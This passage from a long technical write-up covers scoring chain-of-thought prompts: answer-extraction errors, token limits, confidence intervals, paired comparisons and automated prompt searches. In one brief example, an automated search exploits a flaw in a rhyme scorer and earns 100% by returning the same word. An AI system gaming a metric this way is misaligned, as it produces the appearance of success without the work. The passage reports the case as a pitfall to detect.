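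For a given set of outputs, let c be the share that contain the right final answer, m the share where the program misses that right answer, and w the share where it gives credit for a wrong one. Then:

Score = c − m + w

Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with or without the suffix. The extraction program never credits a wrong answer, but it fails to credit a correct one on 1% of all questions without the suffix and 11% with it. The scores are then 79% and 69%, and the evaluator reports that the suffix lowers accuracy by 10 points, although the model's answers are equally good. A generation limit instead reduces the share of questions the model answers correctly, because it stops some outputs before they reach an answer.

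### How a rule misses a correct answer

In the apples problem, where the answer is 9, a model might write this solution:

> 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, so the cafeteria has 9 apples. That is 14 fewer than the 23 it started with.

A rule that takes the last number returns 23. If the same problem has the options A) 3, B) 6, C) 9 and D) 29, the model might write:

> A cafeteria that uses 20 of its 23 apples has 3 left. Buying 6 more makes 9, so the answer is C.

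A rule that takes the first capital letter matching an option returns "A" from the first word. Both solutions are correct, and both rules would have accepted the direct answers "9" and "C". Kojima and colleagues largely avoided this problem by applying their first-letter rule only to the model's reply to their second prompt.

The suffix can itself be mistaken for an answer. In the 2022 template, "A:" stands for "Answer" and comes right before the phrase. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a program that extracts answers to MMLU-Pro questions by looking for patterns such as "A:" at the start of the last few lines. Its developers had to exclude "A: Let's think step by step", which the program could otherwise read as a choice of option A. If the program made this mistake on every question, the model would score about 10% on a ten-option test, whatever it had answered.

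*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error on a set of cybersecurity questions. On 950 of 1,072 questions in one task, the model Primus-Merged repeated the list of options or started explaining before it chose one. When it repeated the list, a rule that took the first option letter as the answer recorded A.

### One set of outputs, three scores

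An evaluator can measure the effect of extraction alone by scoring the same saved outputs with different extraction methods. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) does this with the solutions that Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B wrote for the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Extraction rule | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
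| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule did worst, even though it looks the most careful, because its patterns also matched intermediate calculations. Step-by-step answers make this especially likely because they contain many equals signs. The marker rule missed some answers that the model hadn't put right after the marker.

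Cheng and colleagues found that taking the last number in a model's output as its answer caused scoring errors on GSM8K. Their prompt told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box, but the GSM8K scripts in common evaluation frameworks, including OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, used the last number instead. When another number came after the box, the scripts marked a correct answer wrong. This made zero-shot chain of thought look weaker than it was.

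Solved examples hid the problem because they showed the models a format that the script could read. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the examples with "xxx". Scores fell as more text was replaced, but examples that kept only the phrase "So the answer is" still helped. When the researchers removed that phrase too, scores returned to the zero-shot level. A phrase with no mathematics can't teach a model to solve word problems, so the benefit must have come largely from the format.

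After the researchers changed the script to read the answer from the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the others. This comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot score. They applied the correction to every condition in their later experiments, on which they based their conclusion that strong models hardly need solved examples. When they varied the number of examples, any advantage from including them was only about 0.2 points.

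All of these prompts asked for reasoning, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding a suffix, but the same error would distort that measurement. If the script reads direct answers correctly but misses 10% of the boxed ones, the measured effect of asking for reasoning is too low by the score those missed answers would have earned.

Extraction rules have to match the format the prompt asks for. Liquid AI's program for GSM8K looks first for a box, then a hash marker, then phrases such as "answer is", and finally a number near the end. The company built it because small models often give their answers in an unexpected format. Its looser scoring option also accepts any output that contains the reference answer, which can mark wrong answers correct. For example, a reference answer of 5 would match an incorrect 15.

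In an earlier paper, *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K under the extraction rules of three evaluation frameworks. They also compared extracted answers with human labels on a wider range of tasks. The best framework's rules extracted 74.4% of the answers correctly, while a small language model they had trained for extraction got 93.4% right.

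### Five ways to read a reasoning model

Models that write long chains of thought are especially hard to score. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried five extraction methods on five such models. The methods ranged from a strict search for phrases like "The answer is" to a rule that took the last single capital letter. One method also added answer-formatting instructions to the prompt, so its results reflect changes in the models' outputs as well as in the extraction.

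On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strict rule and 68.4% under a rule that allowed more wordings. The differences on GSM8K, where the last-letter rule was no use, were larger still:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Flexible rule | 33.3% | 19.3% | 85.1% | 69.2% |
| Several "answer is" wordings | 89.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 63.1% |
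| Format instruction in the prompt | 93.5% | 88.6% | 85.8% | 54.8% |
| Model restates its answer | 95.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |

R1-Qwen3-8B scores 52 points higher than a model four times its size under the flexible rule, but 8 points lower with the format instruction. Which model appears better at arithmetic therefore depends on which row a reader sees.

The last row shows answer regeneration, the researchers' proposed solution. They give the model the question and its own reasoning, add "Answer:", and read the short text that follows. This is close to Kojima and colleagues' second prompt. On MMLU, answer regeneration scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best rule for each model.

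A second call might also raise the score by giving the model another chance to solve the problem. Jo and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the main explanation. When Qwen3-0.6B extracted the answers from Qwen3-32B's outputs, the MMLU score was 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B extracted them. Qwen3-0.6B alone scored only 45% on MMLU in Liquid AI's tests, so it can't have solved most of these questions. But which model extracts the answers does matter somewhat. R1-Llama-8B's outputs scored 68.8% when it extracted its own answers and 72.1% when Qwen3-32B extracted them, which may mean that the stronger model corrected a few.

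### How common the large errors are

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models under the same rules. On one benchmark, the same outputs from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the reference answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The model often wrote the correct letter and then continued in prose.

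The choice of extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median gap among those eight was only 1.3 points. The rules could extract answers from most models' output but failed badly on a few. An average across models would hide those failures, so an evaluator has to check each model. Even a 1.3-point gap matters when the suffix changes scores by about that much, as it often does compared with the default prompt.

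In another task in the audit, models had to identify the attack techniques described in a text, and the program read only the last line of the output. A model asked to reason could name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave them out of that line. Scores differed between zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40, depending on the model. Some of the difference may come from better or worse answers rather than from extraction, because each prompt produced new outputs.

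Scores also depend on how the scoring script treats outputs from which it can't extract an answer. On a task with 1,000 questions, the official script could extract an answer from only two of Gemma-4's outputs, and both were correct. It left out the other 998 and reported a score of 100%, whereas counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

### Why short limits hurt step-by-step answers most

A short token limit rarely cuts off a direct answer, because the answer comes within the first few tokens. A chain of thought ends with the answer, so a model that runs out of tokens when its output is 95% complete can still score zero.

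In a separate experiment, Verma changed only the generation limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Generation limit, in tokens | Outputs that reached the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The lowest score is one correct answer out of 1,319. With a limit of 128 tokens, the same as for most models in the 2022 experiment, Qwen3-8B appears almost unable to do arithmetic. However, the second prompt in the 2022 experiment must have reduced the limit's effect there.

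An output cut off by the token limit can still be marked correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the outputs finished, but 51.55% of the answers were correct. So on at least 10.7% of the questions, the unfinished output already contained something the program marked correct.

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same problems with its built-in thinking mode on or off. The model still wrote about 150 tokens per problem with thinking off, so the study compares short reasoning with long reasoning. It does not test direct answering or the "Let's think step by step" suffix.

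| Mode and limit | Outputs that finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, 256 tokens | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Thinking on, 256 tokens | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Thinking off, 512 tokens | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| Thinking on, 512 tokens | 37.4% | 56.9% |

They split the score at a given limit into two parts. If F is the share of outputs that finish, then:

Score = F × (accuracy of finished outputs) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished outputs)

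With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of outputs finished. Of the finished outputs, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished ones, so the overall score was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. A suffix that makes outputs longer reduces the share that finish, so it can lower the score even when the reasoning is good. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens.

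Ignoring the unfinished outputs and reporting 99.0% would overstate the model's ability. Easy problems tend to need less reasoning, so they are overrepresented among the outputs that finish within the length limit.

The two studies also show how a tight token limit could distort a comparison of prompts. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B scored about 93% in both studies when it had enough tokens. At 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% in Nie and colleagues' study, where outputs averaged about 150 tokens, and 51.55% in Verma's, where they averaged about 290. The lengths probably differed because the prompts did. If the default prompt had produced the shorter outputs and the suffix the longer ones, an evaluator with a 256-token limit would have reported that the suffix lowered the score by 36 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the evaluator would have reported almost no effect.

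Length limits can lower larger models' scores more than smaller models' because larger models sometimes reason at greater length. With thinking on and a 512-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7% of its outputs and scored 18.4%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%. With thinking off, the 27B model scored 95.5%.

Harder problems need much higher limits. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that reducing the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of outputs reaching the limit. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Gemini solved 67% of a set of competition problems with no written reasoning but 17% when its reasoning was cut short. Even a limit of 128,000 tokens can be too low. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached that limit on 150 of 500 runs in programming tests. Raising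 the limit to 250,000 added 3.2 points, and 124 runs still reached it.

A stop sequence, a string that ends the output when the model produces it, can have the same effect as a tight length limit. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before giving any answer, so it scored 0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence and gave the model room to finish, it scored 85.9%. Stopping at the first line break doesn't affect a one-letter reply, but it cuts off a step-by-step solution after its first line.

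Giving the answer its own token limit helps when raising the overall limit would take too much compute. Nie and colleagues passed unfinished reasoning back to the model and asked for a short answer. Compared with a similar method in which reasoning and answer shared one limit, this raised MATH-500 scores by 12.2 points at 2,048 tokens and by 2.2 points at 4,096, where fewer outputs were unfinished.

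### Telling better answers from better scoring

An evaluator who has saved every output from prompts with and without the suffix can find out how much of a score change comes from the scoring.

1. Score the saved outputs again with other reasonable rules. The text stays the same, so any change must come from the extraction or scoring. If the suffix adds 8 points under one rule and nothing under another, the first number isn't yet evidence of better reasoning.
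2. Count the unreadable and unfinished outputs separately for each prompt. An error that affects both prompts equally mostly cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but an error that affects only the longer outputs doesn't.
3. Raise the generation limit until few outputs reach it and the score stops changing.
4. Read a sample of outputs by hand, including cases where the rules disagree.

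The counts from the second check put bounds on the effect. Suppose the default prompt scores 80% with 1% of outputs unreadable, and the suffix scores 74% with 9% unreadable, for a reported effect of −6 points. If the program read everything else correctly, the true score is between 80% and 81% for the default prompt and between 74% and 83% for the suffix. The true effect could be anywhere from −7 to +3 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the suffix helped.

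A low count of unreadable outputs doesn't rule out extraction errors, because a rule that falls back on the last number will return a number for almost any solution. Verma's third rule had such a fallback and still got hundreds of answers wrong that the last-number rule got right.

It also helps to compare the accuracy of unfinished and finished outputs, as *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does. On one of its tests, 95.7% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's outputs initially reached the length limit. After the researchers raised the limit to 24,287 tokens, only 8.1% reached it, and their pass rate was 28 percentage points lower than that of the rest. Some of the gap may exist because the unfinished outputs were on harder problems, so only a run with a higher limit can show how many of those problems the model would have solved.

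The right limit depends on the model and the benchmark. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a high limit, such as 32,000 tokens, and looked at its longest outputs. Qwen3-4B needed about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. An evaluator can also test lower limits without running the model again, by cutting the saved outputs from one long run at several points and scoring each version.

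A high limit can add little to the average output length, because most outputs end well before they reach it. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average length grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, none from wrong to right. But raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens changed 197 of 512 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

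A language model can do much of the work of extracting and grading answers, but its decisions also need checking. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both tasks, with instructions not to correct or complete the answers. People agreed with its decision on all 80 outputs in a random sample. The researchers then checked 120 difficult cases, where GPT-5.4 had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple rule, and found that it was wrong on seven. A random sample contains few such cases, so checking only a random sample can make a scoring method look more reliable than it is.

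To measure how much of GPT-4.1's loss on AQuA-RAT came from misread answers, someone with the saved outputs could read every solution whose score changed from right to wrong and count how many end with the correct option.

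## Alternative wordings and how to tell an effect from noise

Prompts that make the same request in different words can produce different scores. To measure this, Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the 600 MultiArith problems with text-davinci-002. They sorted the phrases into those that encouraged reasoning, those that discouraged or misdirected it, and those that had nothing to do with it.

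| Type | Phrase at the start of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| | First, | 77.3% |
| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| | Let's think | 57.5% |
| | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
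| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
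| None | Direct answering | 17.7% |

The meaning of the added phrase clearly mattered. All nine instructive phrases scored at least 45%, while none of the other seven reached 19%.

But meaning doesn't explain the order within the first group. "First," contains no request to think, yet it scored within 1.4 points of the best phrase, and adding "be realistic and" to the original phrase lowered its score by 8 points. This fits the later experiments with "Okay", where an opening worked because of the text that usually followed it in the training data. The score for the phrase that asks for an incorrect answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have reasoned properly and then given a wrong answer as instructed.

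The table covers one model and one dataset, so it can't show which phrase is best in general. The top two phrases are only eight correct answers apart. The researchers ran the misleading and irrelevant phrases in August 2022, at least two months after the others, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable if OpenAI changed the model in between.

### Searching for a better phrase

Several groups have automated the search for better wordings. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. APE normally has a language model read a few solved examples and propose instructions that could have led to their answers. It then tests each instruction on some training questions and keeps the best.

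To improve on "Let's think step by step", they changed the procedure:

1. Text-davinci-002 answered questions from the 12 datasets of the 2022 experiment, using the original phrase.
2. The researchers threw away the solutions with wrong answers.
3. APE looked for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible.

The phrase the search found begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be sure of the answer. With it, the model scored 82.0% on MultiArith, up from 78.7% with the original phrase, and 43.0% on GSM8K, up from 40.7%. The new phrase did better than the original on six of the 12 datasets. The search scored phrases by how well they predicted solutions the model had already written, which isn't quite the same as scoring them by accuracy.

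Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, selected phrases directly for accuracy. In each round, their method, OPRO, shows a language model the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, along with three sample problems. The model writes eight new phrases, and a second model uses each one to answer about 260 GSM8K training questions. The second model's accuracy becomes the phrase's score. A search normally runs for 200 rounds, or about 1,600 phrases.

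The best-known result is the phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which appeared in round 107. The table gives GSM8K test scores for two Google models. The phrase came at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L, a base model, and before or after the question for text-bison, an instruction-tuned model.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | Text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
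| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| APE's phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Best phrase from OPRO | 80.2% | 68.5% |

"Take a deep breath" was the best phrase only on PaLM 2-L. On text-bison, the best was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", which improved on "Let's think step by step" by half as much. APE's phrase scored slightly higher than "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002 but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L.

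Small changes in wording had large effects on the base model's scores. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines similar wording with the original prompt's "step by step". "Break this down" scored 79.9%, so a prompt could score well without telling the model to take a deep breath.

The search also depends on the model that writes the phrases. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried the method with three sizes of Llama 2 and with Gemini Pro. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), smaller models have difficulty using a long history of earlier attempts.

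Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Use Your INSTINCT*, searched for a phrase by varying numbers instead of words. They fed a list of numbers, called a soft prompt, into an open model, Vicuna-13B, which turned it into a phrase. GPT-3.5 answered 200 training questions with that phrase. A small neural network learned to predict scores from Vicuna's internal values. The program chose each new soft prompt by its predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it tried unfamiliar regions as well as promising ones.

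On the GSM8K test set, INSTINCT selected "Let's think about it.", which scored 74.5% against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". (PaLM 2-L's identical 71.8% is a coincidence.) On AQuA-RAT it selected "I have a new solution.", which scored 54.7% against 52.4%, and on SVAMP "Let's use our brains.", which scored 81.0% against 76.3%. Explanations for why each wording works are easy to invent, so it's worth checking first whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

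### How much a score can move by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error describes how much scores typically vary from sample to sample. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, then:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

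With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard errors of INSTINCT's two scores are 1.24 and 1.20 points. If each phrase had its own set of 1,319 questions, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(1.24² + 1.20²) ≈ 1.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For the 2.7-point gap, it runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points. Since this range includes zero, the two totals alone aren't good evidence that the new phrase is better.

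The AQuA-RAT result is weaker still. The gap there is six questions out of 254, or 2.4 points, with a standard error of 4.4.

OPRO's training scores show this kind of variation. "Let's solve the problem" scored 60.5% at the start of one search and 64.4% in another. The model used greedy decoding, so the two runs probably drew different questions. With about 260 questions, the standard error of each score is 3 points.

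### Comparing prompts question by question

The calculation above ignores something useful, which is that both phrases answered the same questions. An evaluator who knows which ones each prompt got right can do a paired comparison. Suppose the results for two prompts on GSM8K are:

| | Prompt B right | Prompt B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A right | 900 | 90 |
| Prompt A wrong | 60 | 269 |

Prompt A solves 990 questions and prompt B solves 960, a gap of 30 questions or 2.3 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But the two prompts had the same result on 1,169 questions, which contribute nothing to the gap. Only the 90 that A alone solved and the 60 that B alone solved matter:

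SE = √(90 + 60 − (90 − 60)² / 1,319) / 1,319 ≈ 0.9 points

The 95% interval now runs from 0.5 to 4.1 points, which excludes zero. The data and the gap are the same as before, but the estimate is almost twice as precise.

Pairing helps because a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and most of that shared change disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. In terms of variance, which is the standard error squared:

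Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how strongly the two scores move together.

Lin and colleagues published only totals, so readers can't do this test for INSTINCT. Its phrase led to 983 correct answers and the original phrase to 947. That difference of 36 would be statistically significant if the two phrases gave different results on fewer than about 340 questions. If their results were completely unrelated, they would differ on about 520.

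Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many pairs of models, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores was about the same as the standard error of a single score. As a rough guide, that would put the standard error here at 1.2 points, which makes INSTINCT's gain just significant. Two phrases given to one model may agree more often than two different models do, which would make the standard error smaller, so the gain may well be real. A list of which questions the model got right with each phrase would settle it.

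### Asking the same question more than once

A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even with the same prompt. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. With K answers to each of n questions:

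Var(score) = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions are themselves a sample.

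Averaging works best together with pairing. Wang calculated that on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to reach significance with unpaired scores and one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

If a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, the evaluator should average the scores for each question and then calculate the standard error across the 100 averages, because the 1,000 answers aren't independent. Related questions aren't independent either. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

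Different wordings of one question are related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Greedy decoding makes a test's score repeatable but not exact. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, it turns a 60% chance of success into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one sampled answer per question. Averaging repeated runs can't reduce this variance, because every run is the same. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, just to reduce noise.

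### The best of many phrases

A search that picks the highest-scoring phrase also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose 20 phrases would all score 75% on an unlimited supply of questions. Someone tests each phrase on its own set of 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 3.1 points. The best of the 20 will score nearly 81% on average. On fresh questions, that phrase will score about 75%.

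Choosing the phrase with the highest score and then reporting that score introduces selection bias. The bias is smaller when every phrase is tested on the same questions, because the scores then rise and fall together, but it doesn't go away. Choosing the phrase on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids the bias.

Lin and colleagues chose INSTINCT's phrase for GSM8K on 200 training questions and then ran it on the full test set. Its 2.7-point gain is noisy, but selection shouldn't have inflated it because the phrase was chosen on separate questions.

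Zhou and colleagues took their search data from the same datasets they used for the final scores, and they don't mention holding any questions back. The APE phrase's gains of 3.3 points on MultiArith and 2.3 on GSM8K are each less than 1.5 unpaired standard errors. These weaknesses and the phrase's poor result on PaLM 2-L leave little reason to prefer it to the original.

In OPRO, Yang and colleagues searched for phrases using training questions, but their main table lists the phrases with the highest test scores, so they partly selected on the test set. They also report that training scores were often 5% to 20% higher than test scores.

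Even so, luck can't explain the whole 8.4-point gain from "Take a deep breath". If all 1,600 phrases in a search were equally good and the researchers had run every one on the test set, the luckiest would score only about 4 points above the average. The phrase also raised PaLM 2-L's score on two datasets that the search had not used, from 85.7% to 95.3% on MultiArith and from 44.9% to 54.3% on AQuA-RAT. So the gain seems real for that model, though 8.4 points may be a slight overestimate.

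"Let's think step by step" scored highest of 16 phrases on MultiArith, so its score there may be slightly high by chance. A difference of a point or two is negligible compared with the 61-point gain, but it matters a great deal for the claim that this phrase is better than "First,".

Searches can also exploit a flaw in the scoring. When Zhou and colleagues used APE to find an instruction for producing rhymes, it selected one about capitalising the first letter of a word. The model returned the same word with a capital letter, and the instruction scored 100% because the scoring program counted a word as rhyming with itself. When the researchers added solved examples with real rhymes, the same instruction scored 3%.

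### Whether sensitivity to wording is real

Many studies have found that changing a prompt without changing the task can move scores by tens of points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this variation comes from the way answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, varying the instructions and the answer format but not the task.

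When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote an answer and a second language model judged it, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

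The researchers conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of scoring. But on the multiple-choice tests, they changed both the scoring and whether the model wrote an answer, so some of the improvement may come from letting it write.

MATH gives a cleaner comparison because the model wrote its answer in both conditions. MATH scores were stable whether a language model judged the answers or a program checked if two expressions were mathematically equal, so a carefully written program can also grade the answers.

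An average score can stay stable while many individual answers change. People checked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 prompts. On 32% of the questions, at least one prompt led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average. They don't show that the model does better with certain wordings, because 12 sampled answers to a single prompt might disagree just as often.

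Newer studies still find some effect from wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored answer options by their most probable paraphrase instead of their original wording, which narrowed the score gaps it examined on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), changing word forms in the prompt raised Command R+'s summarization score by 23.6% but lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%. Summaries have no single right answer, so that result is weak evidence about technical questions.

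*The Wording Effect* (2026) rewrites the problem itself without changing its meaning, and reports the worst and best scores alongside the original one. These three scores are more informative than a single score, but the best one has the same selection bias as the winning prompt's score in a prompt search.

These findings don't show that the 2022 differences were scoring errors, because Hua and colleagues used recent instruction-tuned models and didn't compare prompts that ask for reasoning with prompts that forbid it. With text-davinci-002 or PaLM 2-L, the phrase could determine whether the model reasoned at all, and the scores changed accordingly. When a model reasons by default, the difference can be as small as GPT-4.1's 0.15 points on GSM8K.

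A true difference of 1 point between two prompts is hard to detect. If the prompts give different results on 10% of questions, an evaluator needs about 7,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, about six times as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

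## Models that reason without being asked

"Let's think step by step" makes less difference after instruction tuning, which trains models to give good responses, because a good response to a word problem usually includes the working. According to *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods, tuning on chain-of-thought data makes a model's responses more step-by-step. A model trained this way writes much the same working with or without the phrase, so it already benefits from reasoning and the phrase doesn't improve its answers further.

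### ChatGPT in 2023

This pattern appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on the 12 datasets from the 2022 experiment, using three prompts: the question alone, the question followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

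| Dataset | Answer cue | Default prompt | Suffix | Effect against cue | Effect against default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% | +30.4 | −1.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 31.1% | 53.5% | 53.9% | +22.8 | +0.4 |
| MultiArith | 79.0% | 91.8% | 96.0% | +17.0 | +4.2 |
| SVAMP | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.1% | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| AddSub | 86.3% | 87.3% | 81.8% | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | 30.7% | 27.7% | 58.9% | +28.2 | +31.2 |
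| Last Letters | 1.0% | 2.6% | 70.4% | +69.4 | +67.8 |

The suffix raised the GSM8K score by 30.4 points compared with the answer cue, almost exactly the gain it had given text-davinci-002 a year earlier. Anyone who ran only this comparison would have concluded that nothing had changed. But the score with the suffix was 1.4 points lower than with the default prompt, a difference of 18 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

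Whether ChatGPT reasoned by default depended on the type of question. Given a problem about coloured blocks in a tower, it set up an equation without being asked. Given a puzzle about three people swapping balls, it answered immediately and picked the wrong ball. With the suffix, it followed the swaps and picked the right one, although it was wrong about who held one of the other balls. So the suffix still helped a great deal on the puzzles, where ChatGPT didn't reason by default.

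The cue was weaker than in 2022 because ChatGPT received it as part of a message and could still write some working before answering. The true scores for answering directly may therefore be lower than those in the table. ChatGPT scored between 20% and 34% on Coin Flip, which the table leaves out, with all three prompts. Guessing would score about 50%, so the program probably failed to read many of the answers.

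*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023), a second study from the same month, tested ChatGPT on arithmetic expressions. ChatGPT got 74% right with the prompt "Calculate:" and 66% when the prompt asked it to solve them step by step. It already wrote out steps for long expressions with "Calculate:" and answered easy ones directly. Asking for steps lowered accuracy most on expressions with irrational numbers, from 64% to 28%.

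Chen and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had trained on some of the arithmetic datasets together with a step-by-step instruction, and had memorised the instruction. They pointed out that OpenAI had included training problems from GSM8K and MATH in GPT-4's training data. They may be right, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. Worked solutions are much more common for word problems than for joining the last letters of names, so training on worked solutions of any origin would produce the same pattern.

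### Twenty models and seven benchmarks

Khan and colleagues tested 20 instruction-tuned models, from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1, with the default prompt and with the suffix added. They mainly studied prompts that give the model an expert role, such as mathematician, and used the two simpler prompts as baselines. The table shows results for seven of the models on the two mathematical benchmarks.

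| Model | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.81 → 86.96 (+0.15) | 80.31 → 67.72 (−12.59) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.16 → 87.04 (−2.12) | 83.07 → 85.04 (+1.97) |
| GPT-4o | 88.63 → 89.08 (+0.45) | 72.44 → 71.65 (−0.79) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.58 → 87.72 (+1.14) | 66.93 → 69.69 (+2.76) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.20 → 85.22 (−0.98) | 20.87 → 23.23 (+2.36) |
| Mistral 7B | 34.27 → 42.38 (+8.11) | 12.60 → 16.14 (+3.54) |
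| Granite 3.3 2B | 64.37 → 69.52 (+5.15) | 42.52 → 51.57 (+9.05) |

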